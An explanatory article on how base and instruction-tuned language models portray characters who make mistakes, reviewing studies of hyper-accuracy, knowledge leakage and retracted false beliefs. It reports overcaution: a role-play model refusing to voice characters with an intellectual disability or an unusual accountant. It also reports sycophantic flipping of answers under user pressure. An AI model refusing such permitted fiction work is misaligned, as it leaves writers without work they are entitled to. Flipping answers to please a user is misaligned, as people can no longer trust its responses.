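# Base and instruction-tuned language models at portraying mistaken or incompetent characters

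## Base models, instruction-tuned models and characters who get things wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to write fiction, voice game characters, and play pupils or patients in professional training. Many of these characters are meant to get things wrong, such as a small child guessing how far away something is or a detective who accuses the wrong man. Developers build most current models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The second, post-training, turns it into an instruction-tuned model (or "tuned model") that answers requests as an assistant. Tuned models often make a mistaken character too competent, and post-training seems the likely cause.

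In an early example from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a short story about Alice, a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon, with her own estimates of the distance and travel time. Alice has overheard her father say that the moon is about 238,900 miles away. Using her fingers and toes, she divides this by the family car's highway speed of 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours, then divides by 24 and gets 166 days. Both answers are correct to the nearest whole number.

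A child could repeat a figure she had overheard, but Aher and colleagues judged the long division completely unrealistic for Alice's age. The story is a useful example of what to look for because much else in it suits a small child, including the snack stops, the counting on toes and the number too big to grasp. GPT-4 gave Alice the manner of a five-year-old but the arithmetic of an adult with a calculator. A real five-year-old might say that the moon is a hundred miles away and that they would be there by bedtime. In a faithful portrayal, the character makes the mistakes such a person would make, about as often, and keeps to them as that person would. One story from one model doesn't show how common this kind of failure is.

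A model that can't portray mistakes produces unconvincing fictional characters, and it causes practical problems outside fiction. In an example from Aher and colleagues, a science tutoring program will teach badly if it assumes that every student knows the melting point of aluminum. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies simulated pupils whom teachers question to practice finding out how a child thinks. A pupil who already subtracts correctly gives them no misunderstanding to find. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) mentions that psychiatrists could train on simulated patients and officials could try out policies on simulated citizens. All of these users need to know what a person would say, which is often different from what is true. Most comparisons of base and tuned models come from research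 on predicting real people's responses, so they are only indirect evidence about fiction.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer feeds it part of a document, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a confident wrong guess incurs a large penalty. The developer's software then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The trained model writes by drawing a token from its predicted distribution, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

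Most of that text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that Dolma, a public collection, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3 percent of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Any collection like that includes many people being wrong, and training rewards a model as much for predicting a confused forum post well as for predicting an encyclopedia entry well.

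A base model can portray a character who doesn't know something. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a very short story, part human prompt and part completion by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. The reader learns of David's interest in the job from the narration, but Linda never finds out. Marks, Lindsey and Olah chose this single example to make a point, but unlike most of the evidence, it is fiction from a base model.

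Base models are bad at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then wrote about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it on the same task is the standard way to see what post-training changed.

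Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. The developer collects example conversations, each a request followed by a good answer, and trains the model on them with the same next-token penalty as before. As Lambert explains, developers normally exclude the user's words from the penalty, so the model is trained to produce only the assistant's side. This matters for mistaken characters because the wrong assumptions are on the user's side, which serves only as context.

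Next comes preference training. People, or other models, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means A wins about 88 percent of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Marks and colleagues write that developers at this stage reinforce helpful and accurate responses and discourage inaccurate ones. They describe the result as one character, the Assistant, selected and refined from the many the model learned to play in pretraining. Many recent models are trained further on problems with checkable answers, such as math, where only a correct result earns the reward.

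"Tuned" covers several different treatments, and one base model can have many tuned versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters: the base model, three stages of a reasoning version, three stages of an ordinary assistant version, and six versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The assistant version's instruction tuning starts from a checkpoint that had already learned to reason step by step, rather than from the base model. A study that compares only the base model and the final version can show that post-training changed something, but not which stage changed it.

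### One scene, three layouts

Xu and colleagues describe a simulated third-grader named Raphael who has never understood borrowing. In every column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so for 325 − 74 he writes 1 in the ones place, 5 in the tens (7 − 2) and 3 in the hundreds. He gets 351 instead of 251. A user can ask a model for this scene in three ways.

In raw completion the model gets the start of a document and nothing else:

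> Raphael was eight and liked subtraction. He wrote 74 under 325 and began with the ones. Five take away four was one. Then he came to the tens, a 2 with a 7 beneath it, and

The model continues from "and." The text contains no instructions and no assistant. In a faithful continuation, Raphael takes two from seven without pausing and gets 351. But the opening doesn't state his rule, so the model could just as well have him borrow correctly, or abandon the sum and go out to play.

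A tuned model normally reads its input through a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark who is speaking. The system's turn contains a persona prompt telling the model that it is Raphael, that it is eight, and that it always takes the smaller digit from the larger. The user's turn follows, with the teacher's question. Each of these turns has an opening and a closing marker. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model begins writing there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that a chat model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. Without that last marker, it may carry on with the user's message. The markers also differ between models, even between two tuned from the same base, and using the wrong ones makes the output much worse. The template matters to a writer because it puts Raphael's words in the assistant's turn,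 where the model produced helpful and accurate answers throughout post-training.

Prefilling keeps the template and the persona prompt but adds the first words of the reply. After the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the user writes "Five take away four is one. Then seven take away two is". These words begin Raphael's mistake, and the model has to continue from there. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for keeping role-play characters consistent, among other uses. But according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward reject any request that ends in a prefilled reply. Many open models still accept one.

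These layouts complicate the comparison of matched pairs. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested seven pairs on predicting what a human speaker would write next in a conversation. The base models got the dialogue so far as plain text, while the tuned models also got an instruction to simulate the user. This is a fair test of how people use the two kinds of model, but the prompt changed along with the training, so a gap between the two scores may not come from the training alone.

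### How a character can be wrong

Some characters lack a skill or a piece of knowledge. Alice, for example, can't divide. A first-grader in the same set of simulations as Raphael adds by drawing circles and counting, and should reply "I don't know how to do that" when a teacher asks for the sum of three numbers. To write such a character, the model has to leave out something it could easily supply.

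Other characters hold a false belief. A man who is certain that the moon landings were filmed in a studio may be clever and well informed about everything else. He has to assert the falsehood, argue for it, and stand by it when somebody objects, so a model can't portray him just by leaving out facts.

Some characters have their facts straight but reason badly from them. A sheriff knows that the thief wore red boots, sees that Tom owns red boots, and arrests Tom. To portray him, the model has to write a bad inference with conviction. Bad reasoning can also lead to a true conclusion. Caleb, a fifth-grader in the simulations of Xu and colleagues, correctly identifies a mystery powder as baking soda, but he insists on comparing all five of its properties because he thinks they matter equally. If the model lets Caleb skip some of these comparisons, a reader who checks only his answer will miss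 the model's mistake.

The categories overlap. Raphael, for example, lacks a skill and also trusts the rule he uses in its place. The distinction is still useful because a model that can portray a character's ignorance may be unable to argue for a character's delusion.

In every case the error is specific. If a teacher asks Raphael to take 70 from 120, he should say 150. Answering "I don't know" would also be a failure, which Xu and colleagues call under-competence. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar requirements for a simulated student. A misconception should show up on every problem where it applies, mistakes should follow from the student's stated limits and stay stable over a conversation, and the student should otherwise perform at their normal level. Alice fails the last requirement, as Raphael would if he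 suddenly forgot how to add.

### How the portrayal can fail

A model playing a mistaken character often fails to make the character's mistake. In one classroom role-play, a teacher asked Raphael, a simulated pupil with a faulty rule for subtraction, how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. His rule gives 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, and it was the most common fault they identified. They examined 130 classroom transcripts, all chosen because they contained at least one breach of the pupil's profile. Knowledge leakage made up between 36.5 and 66.9 percent of the breaches, depending on the lesson. Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-chat, were instruction-tuned, and classroom role-play is similar to fiction but not quite the same.

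Games provide more direct evidence. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes in which a character overhears speech in a language they don't understand, while the model voicing the character can read every word. Each scene had a second version with a different secret, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), characters used the secret at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. When asked separately, ten of the 11 models usually said that the character could not understand the speech, so misreading the prompt was rarely the reason. One character said "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then immediately mentioned the parking lot. Five of the six proprietary models in the study rarely leaked the secret. That is a success for the newest systems, but the secret was one sentence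 in the prompt, and withholding a sentence is probably easier than doing subtraction the way Raphael does it.

In other cases the character makes the error and then retracts it. When a teacher offers Raphael a hint, he says "I think I went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit" from the larger each time, instead of replying that he thinks he is doing fine. A child who could explain the mistake that way would probably not have made it. Xu and colleagues call this metacognition leakage. It accounted for 7.7 to 12.4 percent of the breaches, although they did not control what the teachers asked, and fewer of the questions may have invited this kind of breach.

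Some retractions are acceptable, because people do change their minds. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes that a simulated student should move to the right answer only when the feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong one. By this rule, "Check your work" should not change Raphael's answer, but a patient demonstration with coins might. Under the stricter profile in Xu and colleagues, he may briefly follow a teacher's directions but goes back to his own method on the next problem.

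Finally, the model can include the error but add a disclaimer. Raphael says 351, and the narrator adds that this is a common mistake and the answer is 251, or the reply ends with a note to the reader about borrowing. Raphael has stayed in character, but the scene has become a lesson. This case takes some care to judge, because many good narrators know more than their characters, and the story about Linda and David depends on such a narrator. The disclaimer is a failure when nothing in the request or the story called for it.

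## How tuned models play incompetent characters

The simplest incompetent character is an ordinary adult who doesn't know the answer to a hard question. In the study that included the story about Alice, Aher and colleagues also tested whether models could portray such a person. They took five general-knowledge questions from an experiment in which 52 people had guessed the answers, and wrote five more. For each question, the model continued a short record of one person's answer. In one version, Ms. Huang can't look anything up and has to make her best guess if she is unsure. The text ends with "Ms. Huang's answer (integer):" and an open bracket. The researchers varied the title and surname to simulate 1,500 people.

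The table below shows the results for the five borrowed questions. Each cell gives the median answer, with the interquartile range in parentheses.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
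| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

Aher and colleagues used the term "hyper-accuracy distortion" for simulated people giving correct answers far more often than real people do. When asked for the melting point of aluminum, real people gave a median guess of 240 degrees, but at least half of the people simulated by text-davinci-003, a tuned model, gave the right figure to the degree. At least half also gave the exact answer to each of the other nine questions. ChatGPT's results were the same, and GPT-4's differed only in that it rounded the speeds of sound and light.

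They suspected that "alignment" was responsible, meaning the post-training that makes a model's answers more truthful. Their main evidence was that people simulated by davinci, an older base model, disagreed with one another widely, as real people do. But this was a conjecture, because OpenAI did not release the details of how it made these models, and they may differ in size and data as well as in tuning.

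The models also differ in the facts they have learned. The median answer from text-curie-001, a smaller model, was between 4 and 8 for every question, including the melting point of gold. A model can't be too accurate about facts it hasn't learned, so part of the trend may come from better knowledge. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, already gave exact answers with no spread for bones and aluminum. Its median for 100 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit was 38, roughly the result of converting in the wrong direction, which is a mistake a person might make. The base model's median was 100, the number in the question, so its wide spread doesn't prove that its errors were human ones.

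These models are now obsolete, but hyper-accuracy has persisted in later ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examines simulations of real individuals, each built from extensive data about the person, including their answers to many cognitive tests. Even with this data, the simulations tended to have perfect knowledge where the people did not, and they chose the textbook-rational answer more often.

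Neither study involves stories, so their results apply to fiction only by inference. The models were also not told to make mistakes in either study. The prompt identified Ms. Huang only by name, so a model could reasonably treat the question as a request for the correct answer.

### Characters who are supposed to be bad at math

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven tuned models on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, and ran the test three times. In one condition the model played a middle-school pupil who is good at math, and in another a pupil who is bad at it. The prompt described the weak pupil as making careless arithmetic errors, misreading questions, second-guessing himself, counting on his fingers and getting anxious. The model was also explicitly told to "make realistic mistakes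 that align with these difficulties." The prompt needed this much detail because, when the researchers first tried a single sentence describing a pupil with above- or below-average performance, both versions produced identical outputs.

They also tried two additions to the basic prompt: a worked example of a weak pupil getting a problem wrong, and an instruction to consider whether the first answer suited the pupil's level and then revise it (self-refinement). The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

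| Model | No character | Weak pupil, basic prompt | Weak pupil, with example | Weak pupil, after self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
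| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most models lost less than five percentage points under the basic prompt, but four of the seven lost more than twelve in their own results. GPT-4-turbo barely changed, and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, didn't change at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25 points, and then another 47 when it revised its answers.

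The worked example showed a pupil making mistakes on a problem about lychees and answering 85 instead of 100. Yet with this example in the prompt, the weak pupil played by Claude went from 74 to 93 percent of answers correct. GPT-4o's pupil also became more accurate, while the larger Llama model's became less accurate. Adding a sample of a character's mistakes to a prompt can therefore make the character more accurate, so the character's answers need checking.

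A low score isn't necessarily a good portrayal. Senthil Kumar and colleagues state that they were only testing whether models would follow an instruction to do badly, not trying to simulate realistic pupils. They had no scores from real pupils for comparison, so Claude's 27 percent might match a child who struggles badly with word problems, or it might be a caricature of one.

Final answers also leave out much of what makes a character seem incompetent, so the researchers devised a score called Degree of Contrast. GPT-4o read the strong and weak pupils' responses to the same question and rated how clearly they differed in the logic of the solution and in behavior such as hesitation or confidence, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast). Its ratings agreed fairly well with human judges' ratings (correlation 0.77). Under the basic prompt, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o (2.7 versus 2.5), even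 though o1's weak pupil got 99 percent of the answers right.

One of the printed examples shows how this happens. Julie has $500, spends 20 percent of it on clothes, and then spends 25 percent of the remainder on CDs. Playing the weak pupil, o1 begins "Um... okay," admits to being scared of mental math, and worries after nearly every step. But it uses good shortcuts, finding 10 percent and doubling it, then halving 400 twice to get a quarter, and reaches the correct answer of $300. Claude's weak pupil also sounds nervous, but gets the math wrong. It works out that a quarter of $400 is $50, changes this to $100, and then subtracts the discarded $50 anyway, leaving Julie with $350.

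A writer therefore can't use Degree of Contrast to tell whether a character is incompetent. The models' own comments are no more reliable. The prompt required the model to label each sign of weakness as it wrote, and about 37 percent of o1's labels were in the category for careless errors and misread questions. In the Julie example, o1 put that label on two steps, both of them correct.

Senthil Kumar and colleagues often saw a model make a mistake and then correct it before the final answer, most often with o1. Yuan and colleagues likewise describe a default tendency to self-correct. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train models to reflect on their errors. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. All seven models were tuned, so the results can't show whether a base model would have left the mistakes in place.

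Describing the pupil in more detail sometimes weakened the portrayal. When the researchers added a racial background to the prompt, the score of Claude's weak pupil rose from 74 percent to between 88 and 90 percent, depending on the group. After self-refinement, it rose from 27 percent to between 88 and 91 percent. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the score fell slightly. The two pupils also differed less when their descriptions came after the math question instead of before it. Novelists usually give characters a background as well as a flaw, so the effect of added detail is a problem for fiction, although nobody has shown that a hometown or a job would have the same effect as race.

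### Young children

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. They ran 1,296 conversations in which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 wrote the lines of a child aged one to six, a task close to writing dialogue for a story. A script supplied the parent's lines. Each conversation led up to one of two standard tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs.

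In one test, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out at the playground, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the parent asks where he will look. The correct answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. Three-year-olds often choose the drawer, and most children get it right by about four and a half. In the other test, the child finds pencils in a candy box and must predict what a twin sister will think is inside.

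The simulated children generally improved with age, and their speech became more complex. This is good evidence that tuned models can hold back some of their ability without being told which mistakes to make. But on the Maxi test, GPT-4 gave a high proportion of correct answers even when playing a one-year-old. In one conversation its child replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a toddler but shows reasoning years beyond a toddler's.

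Milička and colleagues calculated accuracy using only answers that named one of the two relevant places or objects, and analyzed replies such as "I don't know!" separately. GPT-4 rarely gave such replies except when playing one-year-olds. Real one-year-olds would often fail to answer too, so the portrayal was more realistic than the accuracy scores suggest. The comparison with real children is rough because it relies on published child development research instead of new tests with the same script.

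The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest gave the child's age and then the conversation. The second asked the model, as an expert in child psychology, to explain how children come to understand other minds, and then continue the conversation using that knowledge. The third left out the age and began with about 100 lines of a real conversation between a parent and a child.

Their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the real transcripts helped. According to the abstract, GPT-4 was hyper-accurate "notably in the primed-by-corpus prompt type," which used the transcripts, but according to the results section, the transcripts were the most effective way to simulate children of a specific age. The conclusion partly resolves this by separating the models. The transcripts and the plain prompt worked best for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the expert prompt worked best for GPT-4. A writer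 could reasonably try opening with a sample of real speech, but this study is only weak evidence that it helps.

As a side effect of the expert prompt, the models often added a note in brackets explaining the child's answer. In one example, a simulated two-year-old answers the question about Maxi with "Cupboard!" The note says that a child of this age may not realize that Maxi doesn't know about the move, and so would expect him to look where the chocolate was last left, "i.e., the cupboard." But the chocolate was last left in the drawer, and the note presents the correct answer as a typical mistake.

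As with o1's labels, the model described an error that it hadn't written. A writer who skimmed the note would believe that the character had failed the test. This problem goes beyond unwanted disclaimers that spoil a scene.

Milička and colleagues suggest that a base model might be better at playing such characters, and regret that OpenAI didn't offer one for GPT-4. They didn't test a base model, so they inferred this from the difference between two tuned models.

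Newer tuned models still answer too accurately when told to play a schoolchild. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) uses more than 71,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren aged 8 to 11 gave to reading-comprehension questions. It compares them with the answers of six tuned models, which were told to respond as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly." The children got 68.7 percent right in the half of the data used as the benchmark. GPT-5.4 got 97.4 percent, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5 percent, and the lowest-scoring model got 95.6 percent. Writing the prompt in Norwegian didn't bring the scores down to the children's level.

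Balog and Bakken also compared the distributions of individual scores using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. The other half of the children differed from the benchmark half by 0.006, and the models differed from it by 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing, which gets 37.8 percent right, came closer than any of the models, at 0.518, because guessers differ from one another.

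Part of this gap may come from the wording of the task. If most children answer a question correctly, the most likely answer from a typical child is the correct one. A model that always gave the most likely answer would score close to 100 percent, even if it could accurately estimate how many children fail. That would still be a problem for fiction, since a character who always does the most probable thing will hardly ever make a mistake. But it's a different problem from being unable to simulate a child's confusion, and it might need a different solution.

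Balog and Bakken reduced the gap by limiting the model's memory. The model extracted a fixed number of statements from the text, then answered using only those. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) extends this approach and shows why a realistic score isn't enough. Without a memory limit, the simulated people were too accurate with every prompt the researchers tried. When the researchers deleted remembered statements at random, the models matched people in overall accuracy, in how much they gained from hearing something twice, and in how much similar material confused them.

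The models and humans got different questions wrong. The paper's summary is "Models forget; humans misremember." Apart from the smallest ones, the models rarely endorsed a false statement. If a witness in a detective story saw a blue car, a model with a memory limit will probably have her say that she didn't notice the color. A real witness might swear that it was green, and a plot may depend on that mistake. The experiments used test questions, so applying them to fiction is an inference, but they suggest that taking knowledge away from a character produces ignorance more easily than error.

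### Pupils under questioning

Conversation makes it harder to keep a character incompetent. Xu and colleagues revisited moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much understanding, including some with Raphael and his faulty subtraction rule. They asked the model the teacher's question again in four ways: by itself, after the earlier conversation pasted into the system prompt, after the same conversation replayed as separate turns, and after a conversation in which the model under test rewrote all of the pupil's earlier replies.

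GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original pupils, repeated the subtraction failures 61.7 percent of the time when the question stood alone, 90 percent with the conversation in the system prompt, 88.3 percent with the replayed turns and 70 percent with fresh replies. For the science lesson, the rates in the same order were 21.6, 47.1, 37.3 and 33.3 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has to balance keeping the misconception against responding to the teacher.

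The pupil had already failed in every case chosen for the test, so these figures don't estimate how often such pupils fail in general. That choice may also exaggerate the effect of conversation, since two of the versions repeat the exact exchange that led to the original failure, and the increase was smaller when the model wrote its own replies. Still, testing a character with isolated questions is likely to give too favorable a result.

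Xu and colleagues ran the same cases on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5, and found that more capable models generally repeated the failures less often. Extra reasoning didn't help in the same way. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with high reasoning effort than without reasoning on isolated questions, but worse in all three versions with a conversation. Like o1's perfect score in math, this suggests that more time to think may help a model find the right answer. However, the differences are small, and other language models judged most of the cases. Human reviewers agreed with about 81 percent of the judgments they checked.

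The finding about capability seems to conflict with that of Balog and Bakken, whose stronger models were, if anything, slightly less like children. The prompts probably explain the difference. Raphael's profile specifies his faulty method, so a model that follows instructions well can follow it. The prompt for the Norwegian fifth-grader gave only an age, a nationality and a vague warning about mistakes, so a better model has no particular error to reproduce, and it reads the text more accurately. If this is right, stronger models will help writers who specify exactly what their characters get wrong much more than writers who ask for someone "not very bright" and leave the errors to the model.

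Even a specific wrong answer can be fragile. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* tests seven tuned models playing a pupil who has just got a problem wrong. The teacher's feedback either addresses the misconception behind the answer, addresses some other misconception, or only tells the pupil that the answer is wrong. Only the first should change his answer, and the researchers measure this with a Selective Flip Score,

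SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the proportions of pupils who switch to the correct answer after targeted, mismatched and generic feedback. A score of 1 is ideal. A score of 0 means that the content of the feedback made no difference.

On arithmetic problems, the pupils played by Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91 percent of the time after targeted feedback, 89 percent after feedback about the wrong misconception, and 73 percent after hearing only that they were wrong, for a score of 0.10. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the rates were 94, 93 and 92 percent, for a score of 0.01. If a teacher tells Raphael to line up his digits, which he has already done, he should still get 351, but a pupil played by one of these models would probably switch to the correct answer, 251.

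The test is harsh in one respect, because the prompt gave the model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, leaving the model to infer which feedback was relevant. A second prompt, which encouraged the pupil to consider whether the feedback applied to his reasoning, made little difference. Training models on examples of pupils who changed their minds selectively raised the score by as much as 0.56. Further training can therefore reduce the weakness, but the usual post-training doesn't remove it.

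A simulated student can get every sum wrong and still sound like a polite adult. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language, and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

### Characters that a model refuses to play

A tuned model may refuse to portray a character at all. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight tuned models 1,144 character profiles and asked them to introduce each character in the first person. Each profile combined 26 attributes, such as age, job, personality and disability. One of the models, HER-32B, is a specialist role-playing model, which its developers made by training an already tuned model further on playing characters. It sometimes refused to introduce a character with an intellectual disability, citing policies against "dehumanizing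 or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups."

Another refusal concerned an accountant with no education who was also highly neurotic and disagreeable. The model's stated reason was that the profile contradicted itself, partly because such a person might not suit "a stable accounting career." Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such unusual combinations, and they consider the refusal a form of stereotyping, since neurotic and disagreeable accountants exist. The objection about education is more reasonable, although a story could easily explain it. Many fictional characters are badly suited to their jobs, and an accountant who can't do accounts is a good character for a comedy.

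This is fairly direct evidence about fiction, because the model's task was to write in a character's voice. But Xiao and colleagues quote the refusals as examples and don't report how common they were. The eight models they tested didn't include the general-purpose systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also excluded base models, which they considered unable to follow a persona prompt reliably. A writer who wants a character like Lennie in *Of Mice and Men* may never see a refusal, or may have to reword the request to avoid one. The clinical label might trigger the refusals, so it could help to describe what the character does and misunderstands instead of naming a diagnosis.

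## How tuned models play characters with false beliefs

A tuned model will readily have a character say something false. With a suitable prompt, for example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B will speak as Charles Darwin and say that light travels through the aether, the invisible substance that Victorian physicists thought filled all space. Tuned models are much worse at keeping a character to a false belief when someone disagrees.

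Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had two tuned models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. The researchers chose historical characters because there are records of what educated people in, say, 1882 wrongly believed, while nobody can say for certain what a fictional character like Voldemort believes. The task resembles fictional dialogue because the models spoke in a character's voice, but there was no surrounding story.

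For each character, another model wrote sets of 120 short statements. The sets differed in whether a statement is true today and whether the character would have accepted it. For Darwin, they included statements like these:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

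With only a persona prompt describing the person's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge, Llama answered as the character every time the researchers asked about name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in the character's life. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on 300 in-character answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for each person. This barely changed the identity score (98.4 percent), but it raised the score for sounding like the character from 59 to 87 out of 100 on broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. None of these questions asked about the false beliefs.

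### Standing by a claim

In the challenge test, the researchers prefill a false claim as the character's own words, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labels the model's answer as a defense, a retraction, a hedge or incoherent. The defend rate is the share of false claims that the model defends. A hedge doesn't count as a defense, even though the character hasn't retracted the claim. For example, a model playing Darwin is hedging if it answers a challenge about the aether by saying that the matter is complicated.

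Another test uses a question whose answer depends on the claim. For instance, if light needs the aether, it couldn't cross a space without any. The judge checks whether the character reasons as if the earlier claim were true. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted both tests from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog of how firmly models hold false facts trained into them.

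| Model | Persona training | Defends the false belief | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 in-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 300 in-character answers | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Open Character Training | 41.6% | 53.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama's characters defended about 14 percent of their false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues plot the rate for a persona prompt alone but don't give the number. They report that the rate rises with the depth of the method, and prompting is the lightest method they used, so a writer who relies on a prompt should probably expect a rate below 14 percent.

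Sturgeon and colleagues give an example of these retractions in a post about the study. A fine-tuned model playing Darwin says that the aether pervades all of space. When the user objects, it replies, "I confess I am no physicist," and calls the question "quite beyond my competence." It still sounds like a modest Victorian naturalist, but it has abandoned its claim about the aether. The researchers found that models often retract in this way while staying in role, so someone who checks only whether the character sounds right will miss the failure.

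The persona prompt may have encouraged this retreat. It describes Darwin's manner as "Modest, hedging on speculation," and adds that he will acknowledge uncertainty. A more stubborn character might have held out longer. Defend rates varied widely among the 15 characters, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

The fine-tuning material may also have been a poor fit for the task. All 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, and the printed examples for Darwin are about who he is, whether people can truly change, and what smell takes him back somewhere. Such answers teach a model his voice and life story but may never mention the aether. Training on more answers didn't help. Llama trained on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace defended only 3.3 percent of her false beliefs, although the researchers used gentler training settings in that experiment.

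In Open Character Training, researchers write a short statement of a character's voice and worldview, and another model produces answers that follow it. The researchers train the tuned model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then train it again on descriptions of itself that it has written as the character. This raised Llama's defend rate to 62.3 percent, so a tuned model can maintain a character's false belief. However, each character requires separate training, which is practical for the lead in a video game but hardly for a minor character.

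For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice. The misaligned Llama defended 56 percent of the false claims they gave it and reasoned from 82 percent of them. But it defended false claims at a high rate on every subject, including basic facts such as which country Paris is the capital of, so it wouldn't help a writer who wants a character with a few particular mistakes.

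Sturgeon and colleagues use "base" to mean Llama or Qwen before any persona training, but both models had already been instruction-tuned. They didn't test a base model in the usual sense, so their results can't show whether post-training causes the retractions.

### Giving way to the user, or to the truth

The models may just have been deferring to the user. *Believe It or Not* and the challenge test both rely on pressure from a user, so a model that drops any claim when somebody objects would do badly whether the claim was true or false. Simulated debates give some support to this explanation. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), models played people discussing a statement, and negative and neutral opinions soon disappeared. The paper calls these simulated people "inherently agreeable."

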